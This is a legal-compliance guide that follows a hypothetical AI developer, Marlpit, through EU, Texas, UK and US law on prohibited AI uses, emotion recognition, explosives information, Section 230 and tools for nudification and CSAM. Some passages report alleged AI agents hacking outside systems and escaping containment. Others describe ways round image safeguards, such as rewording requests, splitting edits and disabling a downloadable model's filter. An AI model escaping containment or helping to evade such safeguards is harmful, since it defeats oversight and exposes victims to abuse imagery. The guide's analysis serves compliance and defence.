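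The Commission's guidelines apply the bans to both general-purpose systems and systems built for one task. How much Marlpit must do to prevent a banned use depends on the practice. If the assistant itself manipulates people, Marlpit controls the cause and must address it through design, technical safeguards and limits on use. Marlpit need only take measures that are feasible and proportionate, but they must be "effective and verifiable".

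Other bans, such as those on crime prediction and live identification, depend on a customer's specific purpose, which Marlpit often can't see. For these, the European Commission accepts that a provider may have to rely mainly on its terms of use and instructions to customers. The provider can also check for violations, but it must not monitor everything its customers do. Once Marlpit learns that a customer is breaking the rule, it has to act. It could learn this from a complaint, so somebody at Marlpit should be reading complaints.

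OpenAI's *Complying with the EU AI Act’s Prohibited Practices Requirements* lists in plain language the eight practices the Act originally banned and tells customers not to use OpenAI's services for them. But the paraphrase is narrower than the law in two places. It describes manipulation as techniques "intended" to distort behaviour, whereas Article 5 also covers techniques that have that effect without the intent. It addresses customers "located or established in the EU", although the Act also covers a deployer elsewhere whose output people use in the EU. Marlpit should write its rules from the statute, then simplify them and have a lawyer check what the simplification left out.

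A breach of Article 5 can bring a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €2 billion could therefore be fined up to €140 million. The guidelines recommend reading the bans narrowly, because breaches of them interfere most with other people's freedoms and bring the highest fines in the Act. Marlpit's lawyers shouldn't treat every pushy sales message as manipulation, since lawful persuasion falls outside the ban.

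Companies have little enforcement practice to go on. National authorities enforce Article 5, and anyone may complain to them. The Future of Privacy Forum describes this arrangement as highly fragmented. *The European Commission has published an annual report on its review* (digitalGOV, 2026), a summary on Portugal's government portal, says the Commission knew of no reported breaches by June 2026. The same summary notes that the enforcement rules did not yet apply, so the lack of reported breaches doesn't prove that companies were complying. The Commission's guidelines can't settle doubtful cases either, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation, according to *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (European Commission, 2025).

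### Texas and the question of intent

Texas bans some similar practices, but its act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, depends mostly on the developer's intent. It prohibits developing or deploying an AI system in a way that "intentionally aims" to encourage self-harm, violence or crime. It also prohibits developing or deploying one with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, though a worse outcome for one group isn't enough by itself to prove that intent. Some other bans, including the one on systems for making unlawful deepfakes, apply only if the harmful aim is the developer's "sole intent". The deepfake ban will almost never cover a general photo editor, because most of what people do with it is harmless.

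Suppose a shop builds a chatbot on Marlpit's API, and the chatbot learns to frighten elderly customers into buying alarm systems they can't afford. Nobody at the shop or at Marlpit planned this. In the EU, the effect alone could breach the law if the harm is significant. In Texas, the ban on manipulation wouldn't apply, because nobody intended the result and because the ban covers only self-harm, harm to others and crime. Ordinary consumer law might still apply in either place.

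The act also protects developers from liability when another person uses their system in a forbidden way. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the act, and must first give the company 60 days to fix the violation. After that, penalties run from $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation that a court considers curable and from $80,000 to $200,000 for one it doesn't. A continuing violation can bring a further penalty of up to $40,000 a day.

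There is a reasonable case for basing liability on intent alone. A company that sells a general tool can't control every customer, and this rule lets it release the tool without guessing what a judge will later call foreseeable. But intent is hard to prove, and a company that never investigates misuse will leave little evidence of intent. Texas partly corrects for this by giving a developer a defence if it discovers the violation through, for example, adversarial testing or an internal review conducted while substantially following NIST's profile for generative AI. After a complaint, the attorney general can also demand a description of a system's purpose, known limitations and safeguards. Marlpit's inventory would be useful in Texas even though the law there doesn't require one.

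### Reading employees' emotions from photographs

One row of the inventory concerns an employer who uploads pictures from a staff meeting and asks the assistant who looks unhappy. The EU bans this if the system infers emotions from biometric data, which can include facial expressions, posture and typing patterns, according to the law firm Freshfields. Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* explains that the term "workplace" covers virtual workplaces and the whole employment relationship, from recruitment to dismissal.

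The limits of the ban are less intuitive. CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II*, another law firm's summary, notes that a call centre may not use voice recognition to track its employees' anger but may use it on customers. The ban doesn't cover inferring anger from the text of an email, because text alone isn't biometric data, or detecting a pilot's fatigue, because fatigue is a physical state. The Bundesnetzagentur does give a system that monitors pupils' attention as an example of the banned practice, though many people wouldn't call attention an emotion.

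Lawyers disagree about whether the ban covers inferring intentions as well as emotions. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* reads it as covering only emotions, because the Act mentions intentions in its definition of emotion recognition but not in the ban itself. Freshfields reports that the Commission's guidelines extend the ban to intentions. The statute arguably favours the narrower reading, but Marlpit loses almost nothing by refusing to guess people's plans from their faces. It should therefore follow the Commission and refuse if the employer asks whether a woman in the picture is planning to resign.

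The ban applies even if the employer means no harm. A manager who uses AI to find the saddest person in the office, in order to cheer them up, is still using it to infer emotions at work. A medical or safety reason could make the use lawful, but Marlpit can't tell from the picture whether there is one.

The EU verdict is therefore "prohibited unless safeguarded". Under the guidelines, which cover almost this exact case, the provider should exclude the use in its terms, explain the rule in its instructions and act against customers it finds breaking it. Marlpit could go further and have the assistant decline to judge the feelings of people in workplace pictures. The assistant shouldn't refuse to write "everyone is smiling" under a photo of the office party, though, because Recital 18 of the AI Act excludes the mere detection of an obvious expression from emotion recognition, unless the system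 uses it to infer an emotion.

The Act classes emotion recognition systems that it does not ban, such as those used outside work and education, as high-risk. Under the guidelines, the provider's duties apply even to a product that an autistic person uses privately to understand others, so Marlpit would take on those duties if it advertised its assistant for that purpose.

Texas has no equivalent ban for private employers. Its act restricts government bodies' use of biometric data to identify people, and the definition of biometric data for that restriction excludes photographs and anything generated from them. A staff picture that can contain biometric data in Munich therefore contains none under that definition in Houston. The Texas verdict would be "lawful but restricted by choice" if Marlpit wanted a single rule for all its customers, and "lawful" otherwise.

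### Scoring people who claim benefits

In another row, a welfare office uploads claimants' files and asks the assistant to score from 1 to 100 how far to trust each person. The assistant can easily produce the scores, and an overworked official may come to rely on them. Whether the EU bans this use depends on what information the score is based on and what happens to the person afterwards.

Suppose the office bases a claimant's score partly on her social-media posts and unpaid parking fines, and delays her housing allowance because the score is low. This looks like banned social scoring, because the data come from contexts unrelated to her claim and the delay harms her. If the office uses only her declared income and previous claims, the data are related to the decision. The ban could still apply if the treatment is disproportionate, for instance if she loses a year's support over one late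 form.

Even a fair score can trigger other rules. The AI Act classes systems that evaluate people's eligibility for essential public benefits as high-risk and imposes duties on data quality, transparency and human oversight. The European Commission warns that a high-risk system can also be prohibited if it meets the conditions of a ban, so developers still need to check high-risk uses against the bans.

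Marlpit should split this row. Scoring claimants with unrelated personal data, followed by worse treatment, is "prohibited" in the EU, since no instruction to the customer would make it lawful. Scoring them with relevant data is "lawful but restricted by choice", at least for the first release. Marlpit built an assistant for letters and photographs and does not want to meet the requirements for a benefits system, so it can forbid this use in its terms and have the assistant refuse to rank claimants. The assistant can still help an official write a clear letter explaining a decision.

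The Texas ban on social scoring copies much of the EU's wording, including the tests of unrelated context and disproportionate treatment. But the EU ban covers public and private organisations, while the Texas ban covers only government bodies, and only if they intend to assign a social score. A welfare office in Dallas could therefore break the Texas law, while a private charity using the same method to decide who receives food parcels would not violate this ban.

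### Instructions for explosives

The assistant can also answer questions about chemistry, and some of the people asking will want to build a bomb. US federal law doesn't ban all information about making bombs. Section 842(p) of Title 18 of the US Code makes it a crime to teach or distribute information about making or using explosives if the person doing so intends it to be used for a federal crime of violence, or knows that a particular recipient intends to use it for one.

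A textbook publisher meets neither condition, and neither would Marlpit if a student asked why certain compounds are unstable. But if a user first wrote that he wanted to attack his former workplace, a human expert who read that message and then gave him instructions would have the knowledge that the statute requires. It is much less clear whether Marlpit would, because the model would have processed the message but perhaps no employee would have seen it. A court would have to decide whether the company knew what its software had received.

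In a civil case in Florida, a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. OpenAI has asked the federal court to dismiss the case, arguing that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. That argument is weaker for a company whose safety filter had flagged the conversation. Avoiding filters to stay ignorant won't always protect a developer, however, because in other cases liability can depend on what it could have foreseen.

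Marlpit should split this row by what the user has revealed. Instructions for someone who has announced a violent plan are "prohibited". Detailed instructions for someone who has given no reason are, under the federal statute, "lawful but restricted by choice", but Marlpit should still refuse to provide them. A mistake could kill people, and people who use explosives for a living lose little from a refusal because they have training and manuals. Mining history, safety rules and ordinary chemistry are "lawful", and blocking them would be over-refusal.

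British law is stricter. Section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offence to collect information of a kind likely to be useful to a terrorist, even for a person with no violent plan, although a reasonable excuse is a defence. A use that is undesirable but legal in one country may therefore expose the user to prosecution in another.

### When immunity for users' content applies

In the US, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. If a user posts a lie about a dentist on a forum, for example, the dentist can generally sue the user but not the forum. Developers sometimes hope that laws like this, which protect websites, will also protect them. But Section 230 doesn't cover federal criminal law, so it wouldn't protect a developer charged under the explosives statute.

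Section 230 fits generated text badly. It protects a service from liability for other people's content, but it counts anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating content as a provider of that content. When Marlpit's assistant generates the false claim that a dentist lost her licence, the user has supplied only a question, and the claim comes from Marlpit's model. Marlpit could argue that the user prompted it, but this argument seems weak when nothing in the prompt was false.

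Other cases are harder to decide. If a user pastes in his own false accusation and asks for the spelling to be corrected, nearly all of the harmful content is his. If he uploads a genuine photograph and the editor adds a knife to the subject's hand, the picture is still partly his, but Marlpit has supplied the knife. Marlpit's lawyers should ask which part of the output does the harm and who made it, but they shouldn't make the release depend on winning that argument.

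Two rulings from 2026 show how much Section 230 still protects companies. In September, according to Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now*, a federal judge in California dismissed a proposed class action over cryptocurrency scam apps in Google's app store. The plaintiffs said Google had falsely advertised the store as safe. The judge found that Section 230 barred their claims but let them file an amended version. Other people had made those apps, so the ruling would help Marlpit much more if it ran a store for outside developers' tools than if its own assistant wrote the scam.

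In August, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, made Section 230's protection less valuable even for ordinary platforms. *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* (Cope, 2026) explains that, in *California v. Meta*, the court refused to let Meta immediately appeal a lower court's decision to deny it immunity. According to the technology blog Techdirt, the court reasoned that Section 230 is only a defence against liability and doesn't give a company a right to avoid being sued. Both sources oppose the ruling, and Techdirt accuses the judges of disregarding their own precedents. Their concern about cost is reasonable, because a company that would eventually win on appeal may now have to pay for years of litigation first, and a small developer may settle instead.

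The EU has a different rule for hosts. Under Article 6 of the Digital Services Act, a service isn't liable for illegal material it stores for users if it doesn't know about the material and acts promptly to remove it once it does. This rule could cover a public gallery where Marlpit's users post their own pictures, if Marlpit responds to complaints. It is much harder to apply to the assistant's creation of a picture, because hosting means storing what a user provided, and the user didn't provide the new pixels. The AI Act leaves the hosting rule in place, but the rule doesn't remove Marlpit's separate duties as a provider under that Act.

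So the inventory should record whether each row involves storing, changing or generating content. Marlpit may be able to rely on immunity for storing content, but it should assume that it has none for generating it.

### Unlawful acts that nobody requested

An AI agent, which carries out a task in many steps without approval of each one, may break the law even though its user asked for nothing unlawful. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over agents that had hacked outside systems during the summer, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports the state's allegation that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigations.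 *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* (Katz, 2026) reports the allegation that agents escaped containment more than 80 times, and Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) adds a claim of deceptive statements about safety. No court has ruled on these allegations, but a developer can't expect to blame the software. Techdirt reports that the Ninth Circuit held in a separate ruling in August that under federal hacking law a person, not an AI agent, does the "accessing". Deciding which person is harder. Marlpit should therefore give unrequested acts their own rows, with "nobody" in the column for the user's aim, and judge them mainly by what Marlpit could have foreseen and prevented.

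### Letting a language model do the classifying

Marlpit's lawyers have 240 verdicts to reach, one for each of the 60 rows in each of four markets. A language model could produce them in minutes, but two tests from March 2026 are less encouraging about its reliability than GPT-4's agreement with compliance experts in the study of face-recognition uses.

*AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (Davvetas, Papademas and colleagues, 2026) tests how well a language model sorts AI systems into four risk classes under the AI Act. One model wrote 339 short descriptions of AI systems, each meant to fall into one of the classes. A second, smaller model then classified them, and could look up relevant articles of the Act before answering. The results include precision (for example, the share of the model's "prohibited" labels that were right), recall (the share of truly prohibited systems that it found) and the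 F1 score, which combines the two and has a maximum of 1.

| Class | Descriptions | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 70 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| High-risk | 86 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Limited risk | 84 | 0.51 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Minimal risk | 99 | 0.97 | 0.29 | 0.45 |

A recall of 0.89 means the model missed about eight of the 70 prohibited systems. It also gave about 70 of the 99 harmless ones a label that was too strict. A company that relied on its labels would have released several banned products and applied unnecessary rules to most of its harmless ones.

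Real cases would probably be harder to classify. The instructions for writing the prohibited examples required each one to violate Article 5 clearly, so many contain words from the statute that give away the answer, such as "subliminal". An employer who uploads a staff photo won't describe the request in those terms. Some of the correct answers are also uncertain. Davvetas and colleagues mention a system that manipulates social media to influence voters, which could count as high-risk or prohibited, and they say that legal experts still need to validate the data.

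*OmniCompliance-100K* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) uses real cases instead. A search agent collected 106,009 cases to match 12,985 rules from 74 laws and policies, and language models then labelled each case "permitted" or "prohibited". The best model averaged a macro-F1 of 93.65% on major laws, including the AI Act and EU data protection law. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for the two labels so that the more common one doesn't dominate. On the AI Act's chapter on prohibited practices, however, the four models that the researchers compared by chapter all scored below 80%.

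The low score on this chapter is surprising because the chapter has only one article. The score could reflect doubtful labels as well as weak legal reasoning. Three months after the paper appeared, the Commission knew of no reported breaches of Article 5, so the chapter's "real" cases are very unlikely to be ordinary enforcement decisions. They may be investigations under other laws, or examples from guidance.

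In the same study, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, two models built to detect harmful requests and answers, scored only 28.16% and 38.41% across the whole collection. Marlpit's content filter may be good at detecting threats and still be unable to determine whether a welfare office can lawfully score a claimant.

Both studies used models well behind the best available in December 2026, and newer ones may do better. But even a better model can't supply facts the row leaves out, such as whether the employer has a medical reason or where the claimant's data came from. Marlpit can use a model to list those missing facts and suggest which articles might apply. A lawyer should still decide every row that could be prohibited, including those the model has marked as harmless.

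## Sexual images made without consent or showing children

One row in Marlpit's inventory concerns a pupil who uses the editor to remove a classmate's clothes in an image. A few years ago, the lawyers would mainly have asked what the pupil had done wrong. In the EU and the UK, they now also have to ask whether Marlpit broke the law by releasing an editor that could do this. US federal law still focuses on the images and the people who make or share them, although some states have started to pursue the makers of such tools.

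### The EU ban, element by element

The two bans that the EU added to Article 5 took effect on 2 December 2026, as Radel-Cormann notes in *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* (2026). Point (ba) covers intimate material made without consent, and point (bb) covers CSAM. Both bans apply to putting an AI system on the market, putting it into service and using it.

Point (ba) covers realistic images, video, audio recordings and similar material that depict an identifiable person's intimate parts or depict that person in sexually explicit activity. The ban applies unless the person explicitly consented to that particular generation or manipulation. Consent must also be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, so a woman who once posed nude for a photographer hasn't consented to anyone generating new pictures of her.

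Recital 12 of the European Union's 2026 regulation settles many of the borderline cases. It lists the intimate parts as the genitals, pubic area, anus, exposed buttocks, and exposed female breasts, nipples or areolae. Suppose nobody in the following pictures has consented:

| What the editor produces | Within the ban? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A colleague with bare breasts where her coat was | Yes | The picture shows intimate parts |
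| The same colleague in a bikini | Usually not | Partial nudity falls outside the ban if no intimate part shows |
| A neighbour, realistically nude, on the moon | Yes | The body has to look real, but the scene doesn't |
| A politician as a cartoon with impossible anatomy | No | The body isn't realistic |
| A nude adult who doesn't exist | No | Nobody is identifiable |
| An existing nude photograph with better lighting | No | The exposure stays the same |
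| An existing topless photograph without the skirt or underwear | Yes | The exposure increases |

The ban would not cover Marlpit's "beachwear" preset if it produced a one-piece swimsuit, but it could if the preset produced a thong, which exposes the buttocks. The ban probably doesn't cover sexual text about a real person either, since the article mentions images, video and audio. Marlpit will have to decide in its own policy whether to allow the one-piece swimsuit images or the sexual text.

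The definition of CSAM in point (bb) comes from a 2011 EU directive. It covers people under 18, people who appear to be children, and realistic images of children, regardless of consent. For pictures of a child's sexual organs, the directive requires "primarily sexual purposes", so a lawyer might argue that a boy who faked a classmate's nude did it to humiliate her and had no sexual purpose. Even if that argument succeeded, the picture would still fall under the ban in point (ba), which has no purpose requirement and no minimum age.

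A developer doesn't break these rules merely because its model could produce such a picture. Recital 12 leaves companies free to develop the technical ability, and paragraph 1a limits the ban on releasing a system to two situations. In one, making this material is the system's intended purpose, as with an app that advertises undressing. In the other, the developer may never have wanted the result, but all of these conditions hold:

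- The system's design, training, architecture, capabilities or user-facing functions make the output reasonably foreseeable.
- The output is reproducible.
- Users can get it without significant technical modification.
- The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent the output and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

An editor that can change clothes will probably undress people on request unless blocked, so Marlpit's position depends almost entirely on its safeguards. The word "reproducible" protects Marlpit from liability for a result that nobody can get twice, but neither the article nor the recital gives a success rate at which a result becomes reproducible. A trick that works once in 200 tries is hard to dismiss as a fluke when a script can send 200 requests in a few minutes.

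An app that openly makes nude pictures of real adults can still be lawful if those adults consent. Under Recital 12, its developer should distribute it in a way that allows consent to be reliably collected and proved. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026), of the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, supported the new ban and wanted a mandatory consent request whenever a system depicts a real person. The final text doesn't require this of a general photo editor. A request might make some users reconsider, but others would falsely confirm that they had consent.

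The ban on use is narrower, applying only to deployers who use a system in order to make the forbidden material. If a hairdresser uses Marlpit's image editor to try a new fringe on a client's portrait and it also removes her top, the hairdresser hasn't broken this rule, even if Marlpit's safeguards were poor. A deployer who deliberately gets around good safeguards to undress someone in an image does break it.

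### What counts as an adequate safeguard

Recital 12 gives examples of safeguards, which work at different stages. Before training, Marlpit can clean its data by removing nude pictures, so that the model has fewer examples of naked bodies to learn from. It can then train the model to refuse requests to undress people. When a request arrives, a guardrail can check the wording, and usage restrictions can switch off clothing edits for some accounts. A classifier can then check the generated picture for nudity before the user sees it.

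Other safeguards work across many requests. Abuse detection might flag an account that uploads photographs of 30 different girls and asks for "less fabric" each time. A notice-and-action system lets victims report pictures and requires someone at Marlpit to respond.

Marlpit will need several of these safeguards, because each misses some cases. A filter that blocks the word "nude" won't stop a user who asks to turn a photograph into a life-drawing class. A classifier that examines the finished picture could catch the resulting image, whatever the user typed.

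Under the recital, safeguards are adequate if they align with the state of the art and "demonstrably" prevent the output or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. Marlpit therefore needs test results as well as a list of filters. It also has to account for foreseeable ways around the safeguards, such as rewording a refused request or splitting it into several innocent-looking edits.

The duty continues after release. If a mother reports a fake nude of her daughter and Marlpit leaves the loophole open for months, good filters at launch may not be enough. The recital suggests that Marlpit could follow up on misuse and report it, within the limits of EU privacy law, because it keeps control of the editor through its app and API.

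Under the recital, which corrections are reasonable depends partly on how a developer releases its model, but models published for download are not exempt. Users of early versions of Stable Diffusion, a popular downloadable image generator, could turn off the safety filter by changing a line or two of code, which hardly seems like a "significant technical modification". Retraining a model on a large collection of nude pictures looks more like one, although hobbyists can do that too.

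There is also an argument that the ban doesn't cover a bare model, because Article 5 regulates AI systems, and a file of parameters without an interface is only a model. This would leave a gap, since other people can turn that file into an undressing app in an afternoon. They would then be providers themselves, but they could be hard to find. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026), a policy brief on sexual deepfakes of politicians, recommends that the EU's rules also cover the misuse of open-weight models.

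### Two British offences for toolmakers

The English offences of creating and requesting fake intimate images of adults apply to users and came into force on 6 February 2026 under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026* (2026). Only magistrates' courts can try them, as Bailie notes in *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill* (2026), a briefing for Northern Ireland's legislature. Other countries go further, such as South Korea, where merely watching such material can bring up to three years in prison.

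In England, people who make tools for generating purported intimate images now risk heavier punishment than people who use them. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* added section 66I to the Sexual Offences Act 2003, which sets a maximum of three years in prison for making, adapting, supplying or offering to supply a thing for use as a "generator of purported intimate images". A thing can be a program, electronic information or a service, so the offence could cover Marlpit's app, its API and a downloadable model. A UK-incorporated company can commit the offence even if it acts abroad.

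Whether Marlpit supplied the editor "for use as" such a generator depends on what a reasonable person would think, having regard to all the circumstances, not on Marlpit's own opinion of its product. A reasonable person probably wouldn't see a general photo editor with working filters as an undressing tool. That could change, even though the editor would still have lawful uses, if Marlpit advertised it with the slogan "Restyle anyone in any photo", saw thousands of users undress strangers, and did nothing.

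The offence doesn't require proof that anyone made an image without consent. Consent matters only for the "all reasonable steps" defence, which concerns preventing use without consent. An app that makes nude pictures only of willing adults would therefore have to rely on this defence, whereas the EU's ban doesn't apply to pictures made with proper consent.

"All reasonable steps" also looks stricter than the EU's "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. Suppose Marlpit decided against checking finished pictures for nudity because the check would add half a second to each edit. Its other safeguards might still satisfy a European regulator, but an English prosecutor could ask why Marlpit didn't take such an easy step.

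The two systems also set different thresholds for nudity. English law generally treats a person covered only by underwear as being in an intimate state, so an image edited to show someone in lingerie could fall outside the EU ban but still be a fake intimate image in England. If Marlpit wants one nudity filter for both markets, it should use the English standard.

The Act protects internet services that only transmit other people's information. It also protects services that host a user's upload without knowing it is a generator, if they remove it promptly once they find out. A website where users share models could rely on this protection. Marlpit couldn't rely on it for its own editor, because no user supplied the editor.

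The offence for CSAM tools, in section 46A, is harsher. It carries up to five years in prison and covers possessing a tool as well as making or supplying one. The law's definition of a CSAM image includes realistic fakes and some drawings and cartoons. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* gives people who possess or supply a tool, but not those who make one, a defence if they neither knew nor had cause to suspect what it was. Having taken all reasonable steps is not a defence for anyone.

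The offence covers only a thing made or adapted "for use for" creating such images, so it doesn't seem to put every developer of a general image model at risk. Marlpit could argue that its editor falls outside the offence because it made the editor for holiday photographs. That seems the better reading, but section 46A lacks the reasonable-person test in section 66I for deciding what a tool is for. Marlpit's lawyers can't be sure how a court would treat a company that knew its editor made CSAM and kept supplying it.

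Section 46A does not yet appear to have a start date. The official text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* from 25 August 2026 marked it as prospective. Ministers can bring it into force by regulations under the Act, so Marlpit should check its status again just before launch. Marlpit must take care even before the section takes effect, because making an indecent fake photograph of a child has long been a crime in England under the Protection of Children Act 1978.

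The 2026 Act also affects the text assistant. It extends the offence of possessing "paedophile manuals" to guidance on AI-generated abuse images, according to the government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet*. Marlpit therefore needs a row for requests to write such a guide, even though they involve no picture.

### American law mostly follows the picture

The Take It Down Act, which President Donald Trump signed in May 2025, deals with the publication and removal of intimate images. It makes it a federal crime, with some conditions and exceptions, to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without their consent. The ban also covers "digital forgeries", meaning fakes that a reasonable person couldn't distinguish from real pictures.

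For an image of an adult, prosecutors must also show that the publisher intended or caused harm, and the maximum sentence is two years. For an image of a minor, they must show an intention to humiliate, harass or degrade the child or to satisfy sexual desire, and the maximum is three years. A user who makes a fake nude and keeps it on his phone doesn't commit this offence. Marlpit doesn't obviously commit it either when the editor returns the picture to the person who asked for it.

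Since May 2026, the Act has also required platforms that mainly host users' content to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The UK's new legislation also introduces a 48-hour duty, according to Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime* (2026). The EU sets no fixed deadline, according to Shultz and colleagues. If Marlpit opens a public gallery, it should build a process that removes these images within 48 hours everywhere. Fast removal won't make a dangerous editor safe, though, because a victim's classmates may save the picture within minutes.

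Federal law on CSAM is much tougher, and it covers possession as well as distribution. It includes computer-generated images indistinguishable from those of a real child in sexually explicit conduct, and photographs altered to make an identifiable child appear to engage in it. Nudity alone doesn't count as sexually explicit conduct unless the picture displays the genitals or pubic area in a lascivious way, so whether a fake nude of a classmate qualifies depends on what it shows and how. If someone publishes the image to humiliate the classmate, the Take It Down Act can apply even if the CSAM statute doesn't.

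Banning sexual images of invented children raises a constitutional problem. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on images that merely appeared to show minors, partly because nobody had abused a child to make them. Prosecutors can instead use a federal obscenity statute that covers sexual images of children even if the children don't exist. Obscenity is harder to prove because a jury has to consider, among other things, whether the image is patently offensive and lacks serious value.

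Prosecutors applied this statute to AI images in *United States v. Anderegg*. They accused a Wisconsin man, Steven Anderegg, of using Stable Diffusion to make thousands of sexual images of children and of sending some to a 15-year-old boy. In February 2025, a federal judge dismissed the charge of possessing obscene images, relying on *Stanley v. Georgia*, a 1969 decision that protects possession of obscene material at home. The judge left in place the charges of producing and distributing the images and of sending obscene material to a minor. The government appealed the dismissal to the Seventh Circuit.

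The dismissal offers developers little reassurance, because it concerned a private person keeping images at home, not a company that makes them on its own servers and sends them to customers. The ruling also didn't protect images of real children. However, the prosecutors charged the user and not the company behind Stable Diffusion. These federal crimes generally require knowledge, which is hard to prove against a developer that has tried to block the images and easier to prove against one that has ignored repeated reports.

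Some states target the tools used to make these images. Since July 2025, it has been a felony in Tennessee to knowingly produce, distribute or possess technology specifically designed to create AI-generated CSAM. Texas applies its "sole intent" test to systems for producing CSAM or unlawful deepfakes. In 2024, San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 undressing websites under California's consumer-protection law, so a state may not need a special statute to act.

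California's 2025 amendments also allow action against companies that knowingly help services whose primary purpose is making sexual deepfakes, including companies that keep supplying such a service after receiving evidence of what it does. Marlpit could easily become such a supplier through its API. Somebody might register as a fashion business, build an undressing app on the API and sell subscriptions. Marlpit should be able to find out which customer sent a picture and cut that customer off the same day.

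### The classmate's photograph in three legal systems

For the pupil who undresses a classmate under 18, the answers come out roughly like this:

| Question | EU | England | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the pupil commit a crime by making the picture? | Depends on national criminal law | Yes, if the picture is indecent | Depends on what it shows, and on state law |
| Does he commit one by sharing it? | Depends on national criminal law | Yes, if the picture is indecent | Yes, if he publishes it to humiliate her |
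| Can Marlpit break the law by releasing the editor? | Yes, if its safeguards are inadequate | Yes, if a reasonable person would think Marlpit supplied it to make fake intimate images | Unlikely under federal law without knowledge; possible under some state laws |
| What would help Marlpit most? | Evidence that safeguards work and that it corrects misuse | Proof that it took all reasonable steps | Evidence that it neither intended nor knowingly helped the misuse |
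| Maximum penalty for the toolmaker | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | A fine, and three years in prison for individuals | Varies by statute |
| What is in force? | Both bans, since 2 December 2026 | Section 66I, since 29 June 2026; section 46A appears pending | The Take It Down Act and federal CSAM law; state laws vary |

The table leaves out whether the boy is old enough to be prosecuted, which depends on the country or state. Marlpit is responsible for the editor whatever the boy's age. The answer for England about Marlpit relies on section 66I, which concerns fake images of adults. The classmate's picture wouldn't be one, but an editor that undresses children will almost certainly undress adults too.

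Marlpit should record the classmate row as "prohibited" in all three markets, because no version of that use is lawful. Images of an adult who hasn't consented should also be marked "prohibited" in the EU and England. Private creation may be legal in some American states, but Marlpit can't tell whether a user will keep the picture private, so it should mark the use "prohibited" there too. Pictures of consenting adults need a separate row marked "lawful but restricted by choice", because Marlpit doesn't want to run a system for checking consent.

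### Is "reasonable and adequate" too vague?

Developers can fairly complain that the EU's standard sets no numerical target. Suppose users try to undress someone in 100 of the editor's ten million monthly edits, and the safeguards stop 95 of those attempts, so five fake nudes get out every month. Article 5 requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" this output, and safeguards that fail five times a month could look unreliable. Recital 12 accepts safeguards that "sufficiently reduce" the likelihood, so 95% might be enough. Recitals help courts interpret an article but can't override it, so Marlpit shouldn't count on the softer wording.

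The size of the fine makes this worse, because a company that fears it may refuse every picture with bare skin in it, including a swimming club's team photograph and a patient's picture of a rash. These refusals are lawful, but they are over-refusals that affect people who have done nothing wrong.

Recital 14 of the regulation describes the bans as closely tailored, partly because developers of general tools need only take "reasonable and adequate" measures. Recital 12 ties adequacy to the state of the art and to demonstrated results for the specific system, so a company can at least compare its safeguards with those of other editors and measure how often they fail. A fixed list of measures would be clearer, but it would soon go out of date, and some companies would do only what it required even after users had found a way around it.

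This reply is more convincing when applied to a company with no filters than to one whose safeguards are close to the legal standard. Developers rarely publish their failure rates, so a small company can't easily find out what the state of the art is. The vagueness objection also seems stronger in England, where the accused has to prove they took "all reasonable steps" and can go to prison.

According to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*, the Commission has published draft guidelines on the new bans and will take comments until 8 January 2027. The guidelines may help Marlpit, but if it launches before the final version, it should record which safeguards it considered, why it rejected any of them and what its tests found. That record would also support the English defence, provided Marlpit had a stronger reason for rejecting a safeguard than a half-second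 delay.

### Gaps in enforcement

The EU ban took effect before every member state was ready to enforce it. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that 81 members of the European Parliament had raised concerns that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework. Belgium expects to give its telecoms regulator a central role, but its parliament hasn't yet approved the law or set a date for the vote. Austria missed the 2 August 2025 deadline to name an authority and still hasn't named one, according to the Greens' press release *Nudifier-Verbot startet in 7 Tagen* (2026). The 81 members want the Commission to enforce the ban without waiting for complaints.

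These gaps leave Marlpit less freedom than they seem to. Under the European Union's 2026 regulation, the Commission's AI Office generally has sole responsibility for supervising a system when the same company develops both it and the underlying general-purpose model. Marlpit develops both, so it will usually answer to the AI Office, even for users in Vienna. A separate company that builds a dating app on Marlpit's model would normally answer to a national authority. The European Commission says individuals and organisations can also go directly to court.

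On 15 October 2026, the UK government published the Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), which gives the police some guidance. The guidance is non-statutory, and a court will still have to decide what a reasonable person would think of a general photo editor.

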